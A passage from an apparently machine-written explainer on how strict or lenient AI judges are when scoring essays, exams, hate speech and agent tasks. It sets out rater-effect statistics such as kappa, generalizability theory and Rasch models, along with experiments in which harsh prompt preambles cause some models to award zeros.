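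Kappa does fall when there is an offset. Warrens notes that the quadratic version is equivalent to an intraclass correlation, a relative of the ordinary correlation in which a difference between two raters' averages counts as disagreement. But all three judges have a kappa of 0.50, though one is too strict, one is too generous, and the third has the right average but puts the essays in the wrong order. Adding two points to the first judge's scores and subtracting two from the second's would correct both completely, while neither change would fix the third's ordering. We can't tell from kappa alone which of these problems a judge has.

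The average difference, with its plus or minus sign, is the row that shows severity. It is also the simplest to compute, yet evaluations often leave it out. The twelve AI judges that Sunkavalli studied had similar correlations with human marks, from .47 to .56, but their average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, reports several statistics for this reason. Correlations measure agreement on the order of answers, the average size of the error measures how far the judge's scores are from the human ones, and a kappa on pass/fail alone measures agreement at the pass mark. The size of the error doesn't show whether the judge is lenient or severe, so a signed difference is needed too.

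### Dividing up the variance

Generalizability theory answers a broader question, namely how much of the variation in a set of scores comes from the work and how much from the raters. In the ideal design every rater marks every piece of work several times. The variance of the scores then splits into parts. Sunkavalli's twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese essays three times each, with this result:

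| Source | Share of variance | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 56.7% | Differences in quality, as the judges see it on average |
| Judges | 16.7% | Constant differences in severity |
| Judge and essay together | 14.3% | A judge being unusually harsh or generous to particular essays |
| Repetitions | 7.8% | The same judge scoring the same essay differently |

Essay topics account for the remaining 4.5%. In the four-part equation for a score, the judges' share comes from their offsets, the combined share comes from differences in slope and in how judges treat each kind of work, and the repetitions' share is noise. Human studies can rarely separate noise from a rater's reaction to a particular essay, because an examiner who marks an essay twice may remember the first mark.

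These shares also let us predict how a different marking scheme would perform. Reliability here is the essays' share divided by the sum of that share and the remaining error. Leaving topics aside, a single score from one judge has a reliability of .72 if only the order of the essays matters, because severity then cancels out. If the score itself matters, severity counts as error and reliability drops to .59. Averaging three scores from the same judge raises it only to .63, but averaging one score from each of three judges raises it to .81. These figures describe how closely a score would match the average of many similar judges, which may itself be too harsh.

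The shares also depend on which essays are in the study, since more varied essays account for a larger share. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) gives an example in which an AI judge checked short science answers against lists of ten points. A traditional reliability coefficient was .5223 when computed from the judge's verdicts and .5231 when computed from error-free verdicts, so it reflected the answers rather than the judge. In simulations with the judge's error rate held constant, changing only how much the answers varied moved the coefficient from .01 to .68.

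With only one judge and one prompt, there is no variation between judges to measure. Zhu concludes that any statement about the judge requires trusted verdicts, several judges, or several prompts. Compared with trusted verdicts, the judge was clearly lenient, giving credit for 10.4% of missing points and refusing it for only 0.1% of points that were present.

Generalizability theory measures how much differences between raters affect scores overall, while the Rasch model estimates each rater's severity and corrects individual scores. Which one people need depends on what they are deciding. According to Winsteps, which sells software for the Rasch model, administrators of large essay exams want raters to be interchangeable "scoring machines" and accept small random variation. Most serious users of the software are in medicine, where raters act as independent experts and a pass or fail can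 decide whether someone gets a licence.

### When severity is not constant

All of these corrections are less useful for the many raters whose severity isn't constant. In the German exam, 18.5% of the pairings of a rater with a marking criterion departed substantially from the statistical model's predictions, compared with about 5% expected by chance. For pairings of a rater with a candidate, the figure was only 3.9%. Sachdeva and Boudol found significant departures in 30 of 90 pairings of an AI model with a question. An AI judge's severity also depends partly on its prompt. Reversing the order of the questions changed some models' severity, and it almost halved GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the more hateful answer.

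One response is to add an interaction term to the equation, which adjusts a rater's severity for a particular criterion or kind of work. In the hate-speech study, these terms showed that all nine models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity predicted, but were mostly more reluctant to call a comment dehumanising, violent or genocidal. A correction can then use the severity that applies to each question.

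Winsteps' *Extended Rater Representations* describes a further extension by Elliott and Buttery that gives each rater a separate severity and separate thresholds for every item. Eckes and Jin (2021) examine models that add a parameter for a rater's tendency to avoid the extremes of the scale, which accounts for compression.

Followers of Rasch are wary of adding terms to make the equation fit. They see a poor fit as a sign that something is wrong with the rater, the question or the scale, and think it should be investigated. Caution also has a practical basis, because each new term takes data to estimate, and an interaction estimated from a handful of marks may be mostly noise.

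An unreliable reference can make a rater's severity seem to change with essay quality even when it doesn't. The essays in the top fifth by one examiner's marks include some that the examiner happened to overrate. Any second rater will tend to score those essays lower and so look severe towards strong work. Sunkavalli avoided this problem with the English essays by using one human's marks to sort them and then comparing the AI judges with a second human, so an unreliable reference does not explain the compression described earlier.

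Conditional equating corrects for this kind of severity by making the adjustment depend on the score. The equipercentile method does this by matching ranks, so if a judge's 5 ranks above 30% of the essays, it becomes the human score that also ranks above 30%. Low scores can then move down while high ones move up. The method needs enough anchor essays at every score level, and Sunkavalli found that with only 100 anchor essays it did worse than subtracting a constant. It also adjusts every essay with the same score by the same amount, so a long essay that earned a 5 for its length and a short one that earned a 5 on merit still get equal scores.

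## How severe AI judges are without instructions

AI judges usually mark student essays more strictly than people do. But when they check whether another model has answered a question correctly or finished a task, they usually accept too much. Researchers have found both patterns with prompts that give the judge a task, a scale and often a rubric, but no instruction to be strict or generous. Whether a judge counts as strict depends on what it is marking, whose marks we compare it with, and whether a high score is good or bad.

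### Twelve judges, 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli's twelve judges marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays from a 2012 essay-scoring competition. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the scores. The table shows how far each judge's average score was above or below the human average for the same essays. Ten points is 1% of the Portuguese scale.

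| Judge | Portuguese essays (points out of 1,000) | English essays (% of the scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | −21.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | −16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | −21.7 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | −16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | −17.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | −17.8 |
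| Nova Lite | −148 | −21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | −18.4 |

Llama 3.3 70B was the only judge more lenient than the human markers, and only in Portuguese. The gap of 219 points between Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is more than a full step per criterion on average, since ENEM markers award points in steps of 40 on each of five criteria. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Portuguese essays would have passed with the human markers and failed with Nova Lite.

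The judges' correlations with human marks don't indicate how severe each judge is. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest correlation (.56) and Nova Lite the lowest (.47), but the two are almost equally severe.

The Portuguese human marks come from websites that correct practice essays, and the dataset doesn't identify the markers. If those markers were generous, the judges would look stricter than they are. But this would affect all twelve judges equally, so the 219-point gap would stay the same.

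The English essays have a firmer reference, because two trained raters marked each one. In each of the four essay sets, the two raters' averages differed by only 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will usually cover a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' was still 8 to 15 times as large. The comparison is demanding because examiners train to reach a shared standard, while the judges had only a prompt.

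Sunkavalli also expected severity to distort comparisons between judges. An offset lowers a judge's kappa, so removing it might move a strict judge above some of the others. Sixteen pairs of judges did swap ranks after this correction, but the largest reversal was .029 on the kappa scale, and chance alone could have produced one of up to .107. The test therefore found no real effect, though it could not have detected a small one.

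The results on halo are also inconclusive. The judges at first seemed more prone to it than trained raters, but that comparison was between Portuguese essays and English ones. When Sunkavalli had the judges mark the same English essays as two human raters, on the same criteria, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human.

### New versions, prompts and rubrics

The table includes five pairs of older and newer models from the same company. The newer model was stricter in three pairs and more lenient in two. Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient between versions 4 and 4.5, then 133 points stricter in version 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 was 19 points stricter than Opus 4.5, and Llama 4 Maverick was 71 points stricter than Llama 3.3 70B. Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than Nova Lite.

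If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two year groups, marks would fall by 133 points even if the pupils' writing hadn't changed. Agreement with human marks also changed in four of the five model pairs, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that only severity would change. Someone who tracked only agreement would therefore often notice a change, but couldn't tell whether the judge had become stricter.

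Sunkavalli reached all the judges through Amazon's cloud platform, so these comparisons are between services, not models alone. A change in the software that runs a model could affect its scores. Access to a model can also end, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4 before it could mark the English essays.

Severity also depends on the prompt. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric without changing its meaning, the judges kept nearly the same order from lenient to strict (a rank correlation of .89). Rewording the English rubric changed the order much more (.56). Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones changed some judges' severity by as much as 0.79 of a standard deviation of the human scores, slightly more than the largest version change (0.74). Turning off the random variation in a judge's output changed its average score by at most 9 points out of 1,000.

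The table shows that severity also depends on the task. Llama 3.3 70B is the most lenient judge in Portuguese but lowers the English essays' scores by 19% of the scale. Sonnet 4.6 is the strictest in Portuguese but is in the middle of the panel in English. A severity figure measured for one combination of model version, prompt and task may therefore not hold for another.

### Weak essays and strong essays

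Severity can also change within a single task. On the Portuguese essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human marks on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Some of this apparent compression must be regression to the mean, because the essays were sorted by an unreliable human mark.

For the English essays, Sunkavalli avoided this by sorting the essays by one trained rater's marks and comparing the judges' scores with the other rater's. Sunkavalli also compared the two human raters in this way, because a pattern caused only by the sorting would appear between them too. On two of the four sets, all eleven judges grew stricter as the essays improved, while the two human raters showed the opposite tendency. The median change was 0.72 points on a scale with a five-point range and 3.28 points on one with a twelve-point range. A third set showed no compression.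 On the fourth, a set of long stories, the judges grew more lenient as the stories improved, by 2.04 points out of 25.

AI marks for university work show a similar pattern to those for the Portuguese essays. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. All three models marked the weakest work too high and the strongest too low, even though their prompts included how often each grade normally occurs and GPT-5.4's also warned against bunching marks in the middle. Each assignment had only one human mark, so regression to the mean may exaggerate the effect here too.

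Averaging the three models' marks did not remove the compression, because all three models made the same kind of error. Other work also suggests that models share a grading standard. In *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, Jukiewicz (2025) had 18 models grade more than 6,000 programming exercises. Some models were stricter than others, but each agreed closely with the models' consensus and only moderately with the teachers.

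A judge that does well at one institution may not do well at another. Of the three models, GPT-5.4 agreed most closely with the human marks at Cambridge, with a weighted kappa of .609, but had the lowest kappa at Manchester Metropolitan University.

### Severity by criterion

In *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Jiao, Song and Lee (2025) compared ten older models with two certified examiners. The raters marked 120 stories and emails that 30 American college students had written in Chinese. One examiner first gave the models marked examples and guidance on the rubric. Gemini 2.0 was the strictest judge of overall quality, at 1.25 logits above the panel's average severity. Its marks averaged 2.5 out of 6, compared with 3.5 and 3.9 from the two examiners. ChatGPT 3.5, the most lenient model, was at −0.37 logits, between the examiners' −0.20 and −0.81.

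The examiners were generally among the more lenient raters, but they differed from each other by 0.6 logits, so how severe a model appears depends on which examiner we treat as the standard. The study also had few students. Its journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2026), cautions against using the results to rank models.

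Some of these models were lenient on one criterion and strict on another. DeepSeek V3 was 0.30 logits more lenient than the panel average on whether a text did what the task asked, and 0.54 stricter on its language. ChatGPT 4o showed the same pattern, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the reverse, but only slightly. *Judging the Judges* describes a model that was more lenient than a human expert on ideas and harsher on language conventions, but matched the expert's overall severity, so comparing their average scores would not have revealed the differences.

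Even after scores are adjusted for each rater's severity, AI judges and people mostly give unexpected scores to different news summaries. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* covers 17 small models that rated the summaries on four criteria. It measures how far the marks for each summary strayed from what the Rasch model predicted after allowing for severity. The rank correlation between the AI judges' deviations and people's was .09.

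The models had more trouble than people deciding whether a summary was faithful to its article, with large deviations in 75% of cases, against 51% for people. People had more trouble deciding whether a summary was coherent (57%, against 35% for the models). These results don't show whether the models were stricter than people, because the calculation set each group's average severity to zero separately.

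### When a high score is bad

In the hate-speech questionnaire that Sachdeva and Boudol used, a higher score means a more hateful comment, so a severe rater is slow to call a comment hateful and a lenient one is quick to. On 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people, all nine models were less severe than the median person, meaning they called comments hateful more readily, as a stricter moderator would.

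GPT-5.4 was closest to people, with a severity of −0.18 logits, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.26), MiniMax M2.5 (−0.40), Kimi K2.5 (−0.43), Claude Opus 4.6 (−0.49), DeepSeek V4 Pro (−0.54), Grok 4.1 (−0.71) and GPT-OSS 120B (−0.76). Llama 3.3 70B was furthest away at −1.27, which means its odds of choosing a more hateful answer over the one below it were about 3.6 times those of a rater with a severity of 0. These values also depend on the prompt. When MiniMax M2.5 received the questions one at a time instead of all together, its value changed from −0.40 to −1.03.

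Across a larger group of 33 models, severity correlated at .52 with a general index of capability. More capable models were slower to call comments hateful, which generally brought their ratings closer to people's. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest possible reasons, including changes in how companies train newer models and a better grasp of nuance. The correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the differences in severity between models, and models from the same company could differ widely. It doesn't mean that more capable models mark essays more harshly, because severity has a different practical meaning there.

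Most questions have five options, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and each step up should take a more hateful comment than the one before. In the models' ratings, the estimated thresholds for these steps were out of order on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. When this happens, at least one middle option is never the most likely answer, however hateful the comment, so the scale has fewer working steps. People's ratings had a similar problem on the genocide question, which the dataset's creators reduced to two options. Agreement statistics wouldn't reveal the problem, since the models agreed fairly well with each other about violence.

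The models seem to differ from people partly because they read extreme questions literally. Most models and most people agreed that one comment about disabled people was violent, but 75% of people also judged it genocidal, compared with 11% of the models. Severity also varied with the target of a comment. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted, and they generally flagged comments about gay people less readily.

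### The choice of scale

The rating scale can also change a judge's severity. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3. The models rated about 1,000 sentences for positivity or toxicity on four different scales, and the researchers converted every rating to a scale of 1 to 7. The models' average ratings typically differed from people's by only 0.11 points, but changing the scale alone could shift the average by up to 0.93 points.

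The largest problem came from a scale of −3 to 3, on which the judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the judges read 0 as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint between harmless and extremely toxic. If so, a judge would score even mild toxicity above 0, in the upper half of the scale. Longer prompts that explained what the numbers meant reduced the error.

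*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, using six models and twelve graduate students. The models agreed most with the students on the 0–5 scale (intraclass correlation .853), slightly less on 0–100 (.840), and least on 0–10 (.805).

This seems to conflict with Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results, in which finer scales gave smaller errors than coarse ones. The results probably differ because their coarse scales allowed only whole numbers, while Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale. A judge loses little precision on a short scale if it can give scores such as 3.7 out of 5.

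The choice of scale affects ratings most when quality is a matter of opinion. When Li and colleagues compared each model's own ratings across the three scales, agreement averaged about .95 for toxicity but .74 for open-ended chat answers. Mistral 7B's agreement on chat answers was only .48. Scores that the same judge gives on different scales may therefore not be comparable, even after they are converted to the same range.

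### Too harsh or too generous?

Much of the evidence that AI judges are generous comes from tests in which they check other models' work. *OSReward* (2026) evaluates judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. There, false accepts outnumber false rejects by three to one, and in two-thirds of all errors the judge accepts an unfinished task. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku are among the stricter exceptions. In *SLMJury* (2026), false accepts make up 60–65% of the errors of the three best small judges, Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B.

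The ratio of false accepts to false rejects depends on how much of the work is bad. If three-quarters of the answers are bad, a judge that wrongly rejects one in ten good answers and wrongly accepts one in ten bad ones will make three false accepts for every false reject. In *OSReward*, however, most judges recognise a smaller share of the failures than of the successes, so their leniency doesn't just reflect the mix of successes and failures.

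*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compares five AI judges with human experts. On average, four of the judges scored models' answers higher than the experts did, and GPT-5.4 scored them very slightly lower. Grok 4.3 had the smallest average difference from the experts of the four lenient judges, but the largest typical error on individual answers. Many of its scores that were too high were offset by others that were too low, which kept the average difference small.

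Even very accurate judges can differ in whether they err towards leniency or severity. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's ten models were also given the correct answers to difficult exam questions and asked to check 600 responses, and their verdicts were right 96.5% of the time. The share of their errors that were false accepts differed by up to 56 percentage points between models, and more detailed prompts lowered it by 29 points. At this accuracy a judge makes only about 21 errors, so a few verdicts can change the share considerably. Agreement among the judges also settled 553 of the 600 verdicts treated as correct, which would hide any leniency they all shared.

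Laid side by side, the findings differ in more than their direction:

| Work | Compared with | Scale | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays (Sunkavalli) | Human markers | Points | Too strict |
| Psychology assignments (Corsi and colleagues) | One human mark each | 0–100 | Generous to weak work, strict to strong work |
| Social media comments (Sachdeva and Boudol) | The median person | High means hateful | Quick to flag |
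| Models' answers in Arabic (*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*) | Human experts | Rubric made up mostly of faults | Too generous |
| Computer tasks (*OSReward*) | Known successes and failures | Pass or fail | Too generous |

An essay judge is "too harsh" compared with human markers, who may themselves be lenient, while a judge of computer tasks is "too generous" compared with the actual outcomes of those tasks. Because the standards differ, the same judge could be stricter than a teacher and still miss many real failures.

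A judge's severity may also depend on how easily it can notice the faults. Spelling mistakes and clumsy sentences are easy to see, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier findings that AI essay markers penalise small errors that people discount. An unfinished task or a false claim may be harder to spot, and a judge that misses it will usually give credit. Under the Arabic rubric, for example, every fault the judge overlooks raises the score. This explanation fits the results, but a proper test would give the same judges both kinds of work.

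The same judge can also be severe on one scale and lenient on another. Suppose an answer contains one serious mistake, and a judge gives it 70 out of 100 where an expert would give 80, so the judge is severe on that scale. If the judge instead has to decide whether the answer is entirely correct, and it treats 70 as good enough, it makes a false accept, which is a lenient error.

If a judge compresses its scores into a narrow range, two research teams could test it with the same prompt and reach opposite conclusions about its severity because one used weak work and the other used strong work.

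Some models may be consistently lenient or strict across tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the strictest marker of the English essays, and a Claude Haiku model was also among the stricter judges of computer tasks. GPT-5.4 was the only judge of the Arabic answers that gave lower scores than the experts. But Llama 3.3 70B went from lenient to strict when only the essays, the rubric and the language changed, so a model's severity on one task is weak evidence of its severity on another.

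## What happens when an AI judge is told to be harsh or generous

Anyone who finds an AI judge too generous can add a sentence to its prompt telling it to be strict. A similar warning made human raters in Bernardin and Pence's experiment score lower but less accurately. To find out what the sentence does to an AI judge, we need the same judge to score the same work with and without it. The scores could change in five ways:

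| Effect of the instruction | Example | Statistic that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts every score | Every essay loses two points | The average signed difference from trusted scores changes, but the spread and ranking don't |
| Narrows or widens the scores | Weak and strong essays move closer together | Standard deviation, or the slope of the judge's scores against trusted ones |
| Moves the pass mark | Borderline work now fails | False accepts fall while false rejects rise |
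| Changes which faults count | Untidy code now loses marks | Signed difference for each criterion or kind of work |
| Stops the judge grading | Every student gets zero | Share of zeros, and a standard deviation near zero |

Many studies report the average size of a judge's errors, regardless of whether its scores are too high or too low. Every effect in the table except a moved pass mark can raise this average. Accuracy on pass/fail verdicts can stay the same even when a judge becomes harsher, because new false rejects may cancel out the false accepts that disappear.

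Editing the judge's prompt can also make it look as if the work has gotten worse. *Who Drifted* (2026), which is about distinguishing changes in an AI system from changes in its judge, uses such an edit as a test case. The same model scores the same answers again, but the new prompt calls it an "exacting, skeptical evaluator" instead of a "strict evaluator" and gives it a strict rule for ties.

### Two exams and one preamble

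Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, tested strict and generous instructions on two university computing exams. In the first, 570 students wrote computer-vision code for up to 35 points. In the second, 1,038 students answered three machine-learning questions for up to about 65 points. Two people marked each submission, and the average of their marks was the trusted score. Their marks differed by 2.61 points on average in the first exam and 5.13 in the second.

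The judges were 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and seven closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each judge received a short preamble about its role, followed by the question, a rubric, a reference solution and the student's code. The neutral preamble was "You are a strict but fair teaching assistant."

The three-sentence strict preamble called the judge a "HARSH teaching assistant" and told it to award "the MINIMUM defensible score" for any task that was incomplete or buggy, or that departed from the rubric. It ended, "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." The judges could not run the code, and the researchers had removed its output from the submissions, so the judges had to read the code to work out whether it would run.

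Habibullah and colleagues treated a judge as usable if its average error was less than about three times the gap between the human markers, which meant 8 points in the first exam and 15.7 in the second. This is a loose limit, since a judge that is 7 points out on a 35-point exam is a poor marker. The table gives the average errors of some of the judges:

| Judge | First exam, neutral | First exam, strict | Second exam, neutral | Second exam, strict |
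|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.31 | 26.04 | 13.16 | 29.58 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 3.66 | 26.03 | 8.96 | 17.32 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 7.49 | 20.29 | 4.57 | 13.24 |
| GLM-4 32B | 2.85 | 9.66 | 8.03 | 12.18 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.32 | 11.55 | 8.33 | 7.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3.14 | 9.82 | 10.64 | 5.42 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 3.14 | 3.78 | 10.10 | 6.04 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 3.34 | 5.75 | 7.53 | 9.02 |
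| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | 2.75 | 3.40 | 3.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | 4.43 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 | 5.17 | 4.37 | – |

In the first exam, the strict preamble pushed 14 of the 17 open-weight models out of the usable range. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small gave almost every student zero. Larger models tended to be affected slightly less, but the correlation was only −.21, which could easily be chance. The two largest models, both from the Qwen family, stayed usable.

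The closed models became stricter but stayed usable, and at least one of them seems to have lowered its marks by a roughly constant amount. Gemini Flash-Lite's total marks in the first exam fell by an average of 3.66 points (1.52, 0.96 and 1.18 on the three questions). The rank correlation between its totals and the human totals barely changed (.84 to .83), so adding a constant would undo much of the harm, though not all of it, because the correlation on the second question fell from .65 to .59.

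### The adjective and the two rules

The strict preamble combines a harsh tone with two rules about withholding credit. To separate their effects, Habibullah and colleagues first kept both rules and changed only the adjective, calling the assistant strict, rigorous or fair. Across five models, this changed a model's average error by between 0.94 and 2.15 points, and no adjective was consistently the worst. Mistral Small's average error was still 25.05 when it was called a "FAIR" teaching assistant and given the two rules. When the researchers instead put "harsh" into the neutral preamble, without the rules, each model's average error rose by less than a point.

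They then kept the harsh first sentence and added the rules separately, for three models. These are the average errors in the first exam:

| Judge | Neutral | Harsh sentence only | Plus minimum score | Plus no partial credit | All three sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 7.49 | 9.37 | 15.55 | 12.92 | 20.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 3.66 | 5.62 | 10.33 | 26.04 | 26.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.31 | 8.46 | 23.45 | 26.04 | 26.04 |

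The harsh sentence alone added at most two points. The ban on partial credit alone made Mistral and Llama stop grading, while the minimum-score rule did more harm to Qwen. Two other preambles included instructions for rigorous or exacting marking but no rule about withholding credit. Each pushed only two of 13 models out of the usable range.

So the damage came mostly from the preamble's instruction about credit. Read literally, its last sentence turns a points scale into pass or fail for each task, which changes the rubric more than the tone. Someone who writes that sentence only to mean "don't be too soft" may get a judge that applies it as a rule.

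### Three ways to fail

Average error doesn't show how a judge failed. In the first exam, Gemma 3 27B had a larger error than GLM-4 32B under the strict preamble (11.55 against 9.66), but Gemma gave no zeros on the first question, while GLM gave 273. So for the 17 open-weight models and two Gemini models, Habibullah and colleagues counted how many of the students with zero on the first question had earned anything on the second. They found three patterns.

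Five models gave zero to most students on the first question, and at least 85% of those students got zero on the second question too. These models had largely or completely stopped grading. Another five gave zero to between 24% and 77% of students on the first question, but more than half of those students scored above zero on the second. The other nine gave few zeros and marked everyone lower. Adding a constant could partly correct those nine models' marks, but it could not correct marks that are all zeros.

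The selective zeros sometimes contradicted the judge's own explanation. Both human markers gave one student 12 out of 12 on the first question. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B gave the student 0, but its explanation listed credit adding up to 10 points. The researchers read the explanations of two models and found such contradictions in 20% of one model's zeros and 43% of the other's.

One possible cause is that the preamble forbids partial credit while the rubric's breakdown of points requires it. If so, removing the breakdown should reduce the damage. On the first exam, removing it increased the damage for all five models tested, though only slightly for one. On the second, removing it increased the damage for two models and hardly changed it for the other three. The breakdown may have protected some students by giving the judge subtotals above zero, but nobody has tested this.

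More elaborate prompting did not solve the problem either. When four judges marked one rubric item at a time under the strict preamble, only GLM-4 32B became usable again, and Llama gave zero on every item. Another method had each model mark the work under both preambles, then resolve the differences in a third, neutral call. This roughly restored the accuracy the models had with neutral prompts, but took three calls instead of one.

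### When harshness improves the marks

In the second exam, the same preamble made ten of the open-weight models less accurate and seven more accurate. Four fell outside the usable range, including Llama 3.1 8B, which again gave every student zero.

The difference comes from how generous the models already were. Under the neutral preamble, 15 of the 17 marked the second exam too generously. Qwen3-Coder 30B, for example, gave 10.44 points too many on average. The strict preamble changed this to 1.55 points too few and halved the average error from 11.12 to 5.58. Leaving out Llama, the models that were more generous at first tended to benefit more from the strict preamble (the correlation between initial generosity and change in error was −.73). In the first exam, few models had been generous, and the strict preamble made all 17 less accurate.

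As with Grok 4.3's scores for the Arabic answers, a nearly correct average can hide large individual errors. Under the strict preamble, Gemma 3 12B's marks in the second exam were only 0.09 points too high on average, but its average error was 6.79, more than the gap between two human markers. Someone who tuned the preamble until the average looked right would not notice these errors.

A model's failure in one exam also does not predict its failure in another. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B gave selective zeros in the first exam, but in the second, most students who got zero on the first question also got zero on the next. The effects of other prompt features are also hard to predict. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues varied the rubric's detail, information about the usual spread of grades, and the scoring method, but not strictness, in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*. Rubric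 detail mattered most for Gemini 3 Flash, while the scoring method mattered most for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The best prompt also differed between universities.

### A generous preamble

Habibullah and colleagues also tried a lenient preamble. In the first exam, it made eight of 16 open-weight models more accurate and the other eight less accurate, and none left the usable range. The exam's scale partly explains why asking for generosity seems safer than asking for harshness. The average human mark was 26 out of 35, so a judge that gave everyone full marks would be about 9 points too high on average, while one that gave everyone zero would be 26 points too low.

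The average human mark in the second exam was about 30 out of 65, which left more room for marks that were too high. The lenient preamble made Gemini Flash-Lite's marks 17.80 points too high on average and pushed the model out of the usable range, which the strict preamble had not done. The lenient preamble's effect on GPT-5.4's accuracy depended on how severe the model was without it. In the first exam, GPT-5.4's marks had been 4.45 points too low on average, and the preamble cut its average error from 4.69 to 2.69. In the second exam, its marks had been only 1.95 points too low, and the preamble raised its average error from 4.30 to 8.30.

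### Fine-tuning makes the preamble matter less

Training the judges on human marks did work. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five small open-weight models on about 3,900 marked answers from both exams. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. They then tested the models on 322 students whose work was not in the training data.

The models' average error fell from 5.54 to 1.87 in the first exam and from 7.95 to 3.41 in the second. Both of the lower errors are smaller than the gap between the human markers on the same students' work. That comparison favours the models, because the average of two marks is easier to match than either mark alone. In a test that allowed for this, the models' marks differed from the human markers' marks significantly less than the markers' marks differed from each other in nine of ten cases, and about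 as much in the tenth.

Before fine-tuning, the strict preamble raised the average error of Qwen2.5-Coder 14B in the first exam from 4.06 to 23.81. After fine-tuning, the error was 1.89 without the preamble and 1.85 with it. Across all five fine-tuned models, the strict, rigorous and exacting preambles raised the error by at most 0.32 points. The lenient preamble raised it by at most 0.39, except for Qwen3-Coder 30B, whose error rose by 1.02 in the first exam and 1.81 in the second.

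Some of what the models learned carried over from one exam to the other. Training on the first exam alone reduced the average error on the second from 7.95 to 5.36, and training on the second reduced the error on the first from 5.54 to 3.57. Both exams came from the same university, so these results don't show how well the training would carry over to another institution. The fine-tuned judges reproduce these markers' standard, including any leniency the markers shared, and prompt instructions will no longer do much to change it.

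### Personas that barely changed accuracy

In *SLMJury*, strict and lenient instructions seem to have had almost no effect on the best judges, which were small models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and another model's response, and decided whether the response was correct. It was tested with no persona and with each of six personas, including a strict one and a lenient one. In some settings the judge answered immediately, and in others it could reason at length first. Each setting covered 64,824 verdicts.

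| Judge | Type of verdict | Accuracy without a persona | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Immediate | 89.51% | 89.38% | 89.40% |
| Phi-4 | Immediate | 89.55% | 89.80% | 89.33% |
| Qwen3-4B | Immediate | 87.56% | 89.02% | 89.71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Immediate | 86.79% | 86.67% | 76.59% |
| Phi-4-mini | Immediate | 88.22% | 86.86% | 86.93% |
| Phi-4 | After reasoning | 87.17% | 87.26% | 85.90% |
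| Phi-4-mini | After reasoning | 87.61% | 75.70% | 86.51% |

Across the six personas, Phi-4's accuracy varied by only 0.55 percentage points and Qwen3-14B's by 0.08 when they answered immediately. But the lenient persona, which asked for partial credit and forgiveness of errors, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 10.2 points, and the strict one lowered Phi-4-mini's by 11.9 points when that model reasoned before answering. Qwen3-4B's immediate verdicts became more accurate under both the lenient and strict personas, so its gain probably had little to do with severity.

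The small changes for Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B are also weaker evidence than they look, because a strict persona that removed 600 false accepts and added 600 false rejects would leave accuracy unchanged. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests, more detailed prompts made judges stricter in this way, while accuracy stayed similar. We would need the false accepts and false rejects under each persona to know whether the top judges in *SLMJury* kept the same severity.

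### Does a reference answer limit the effect?

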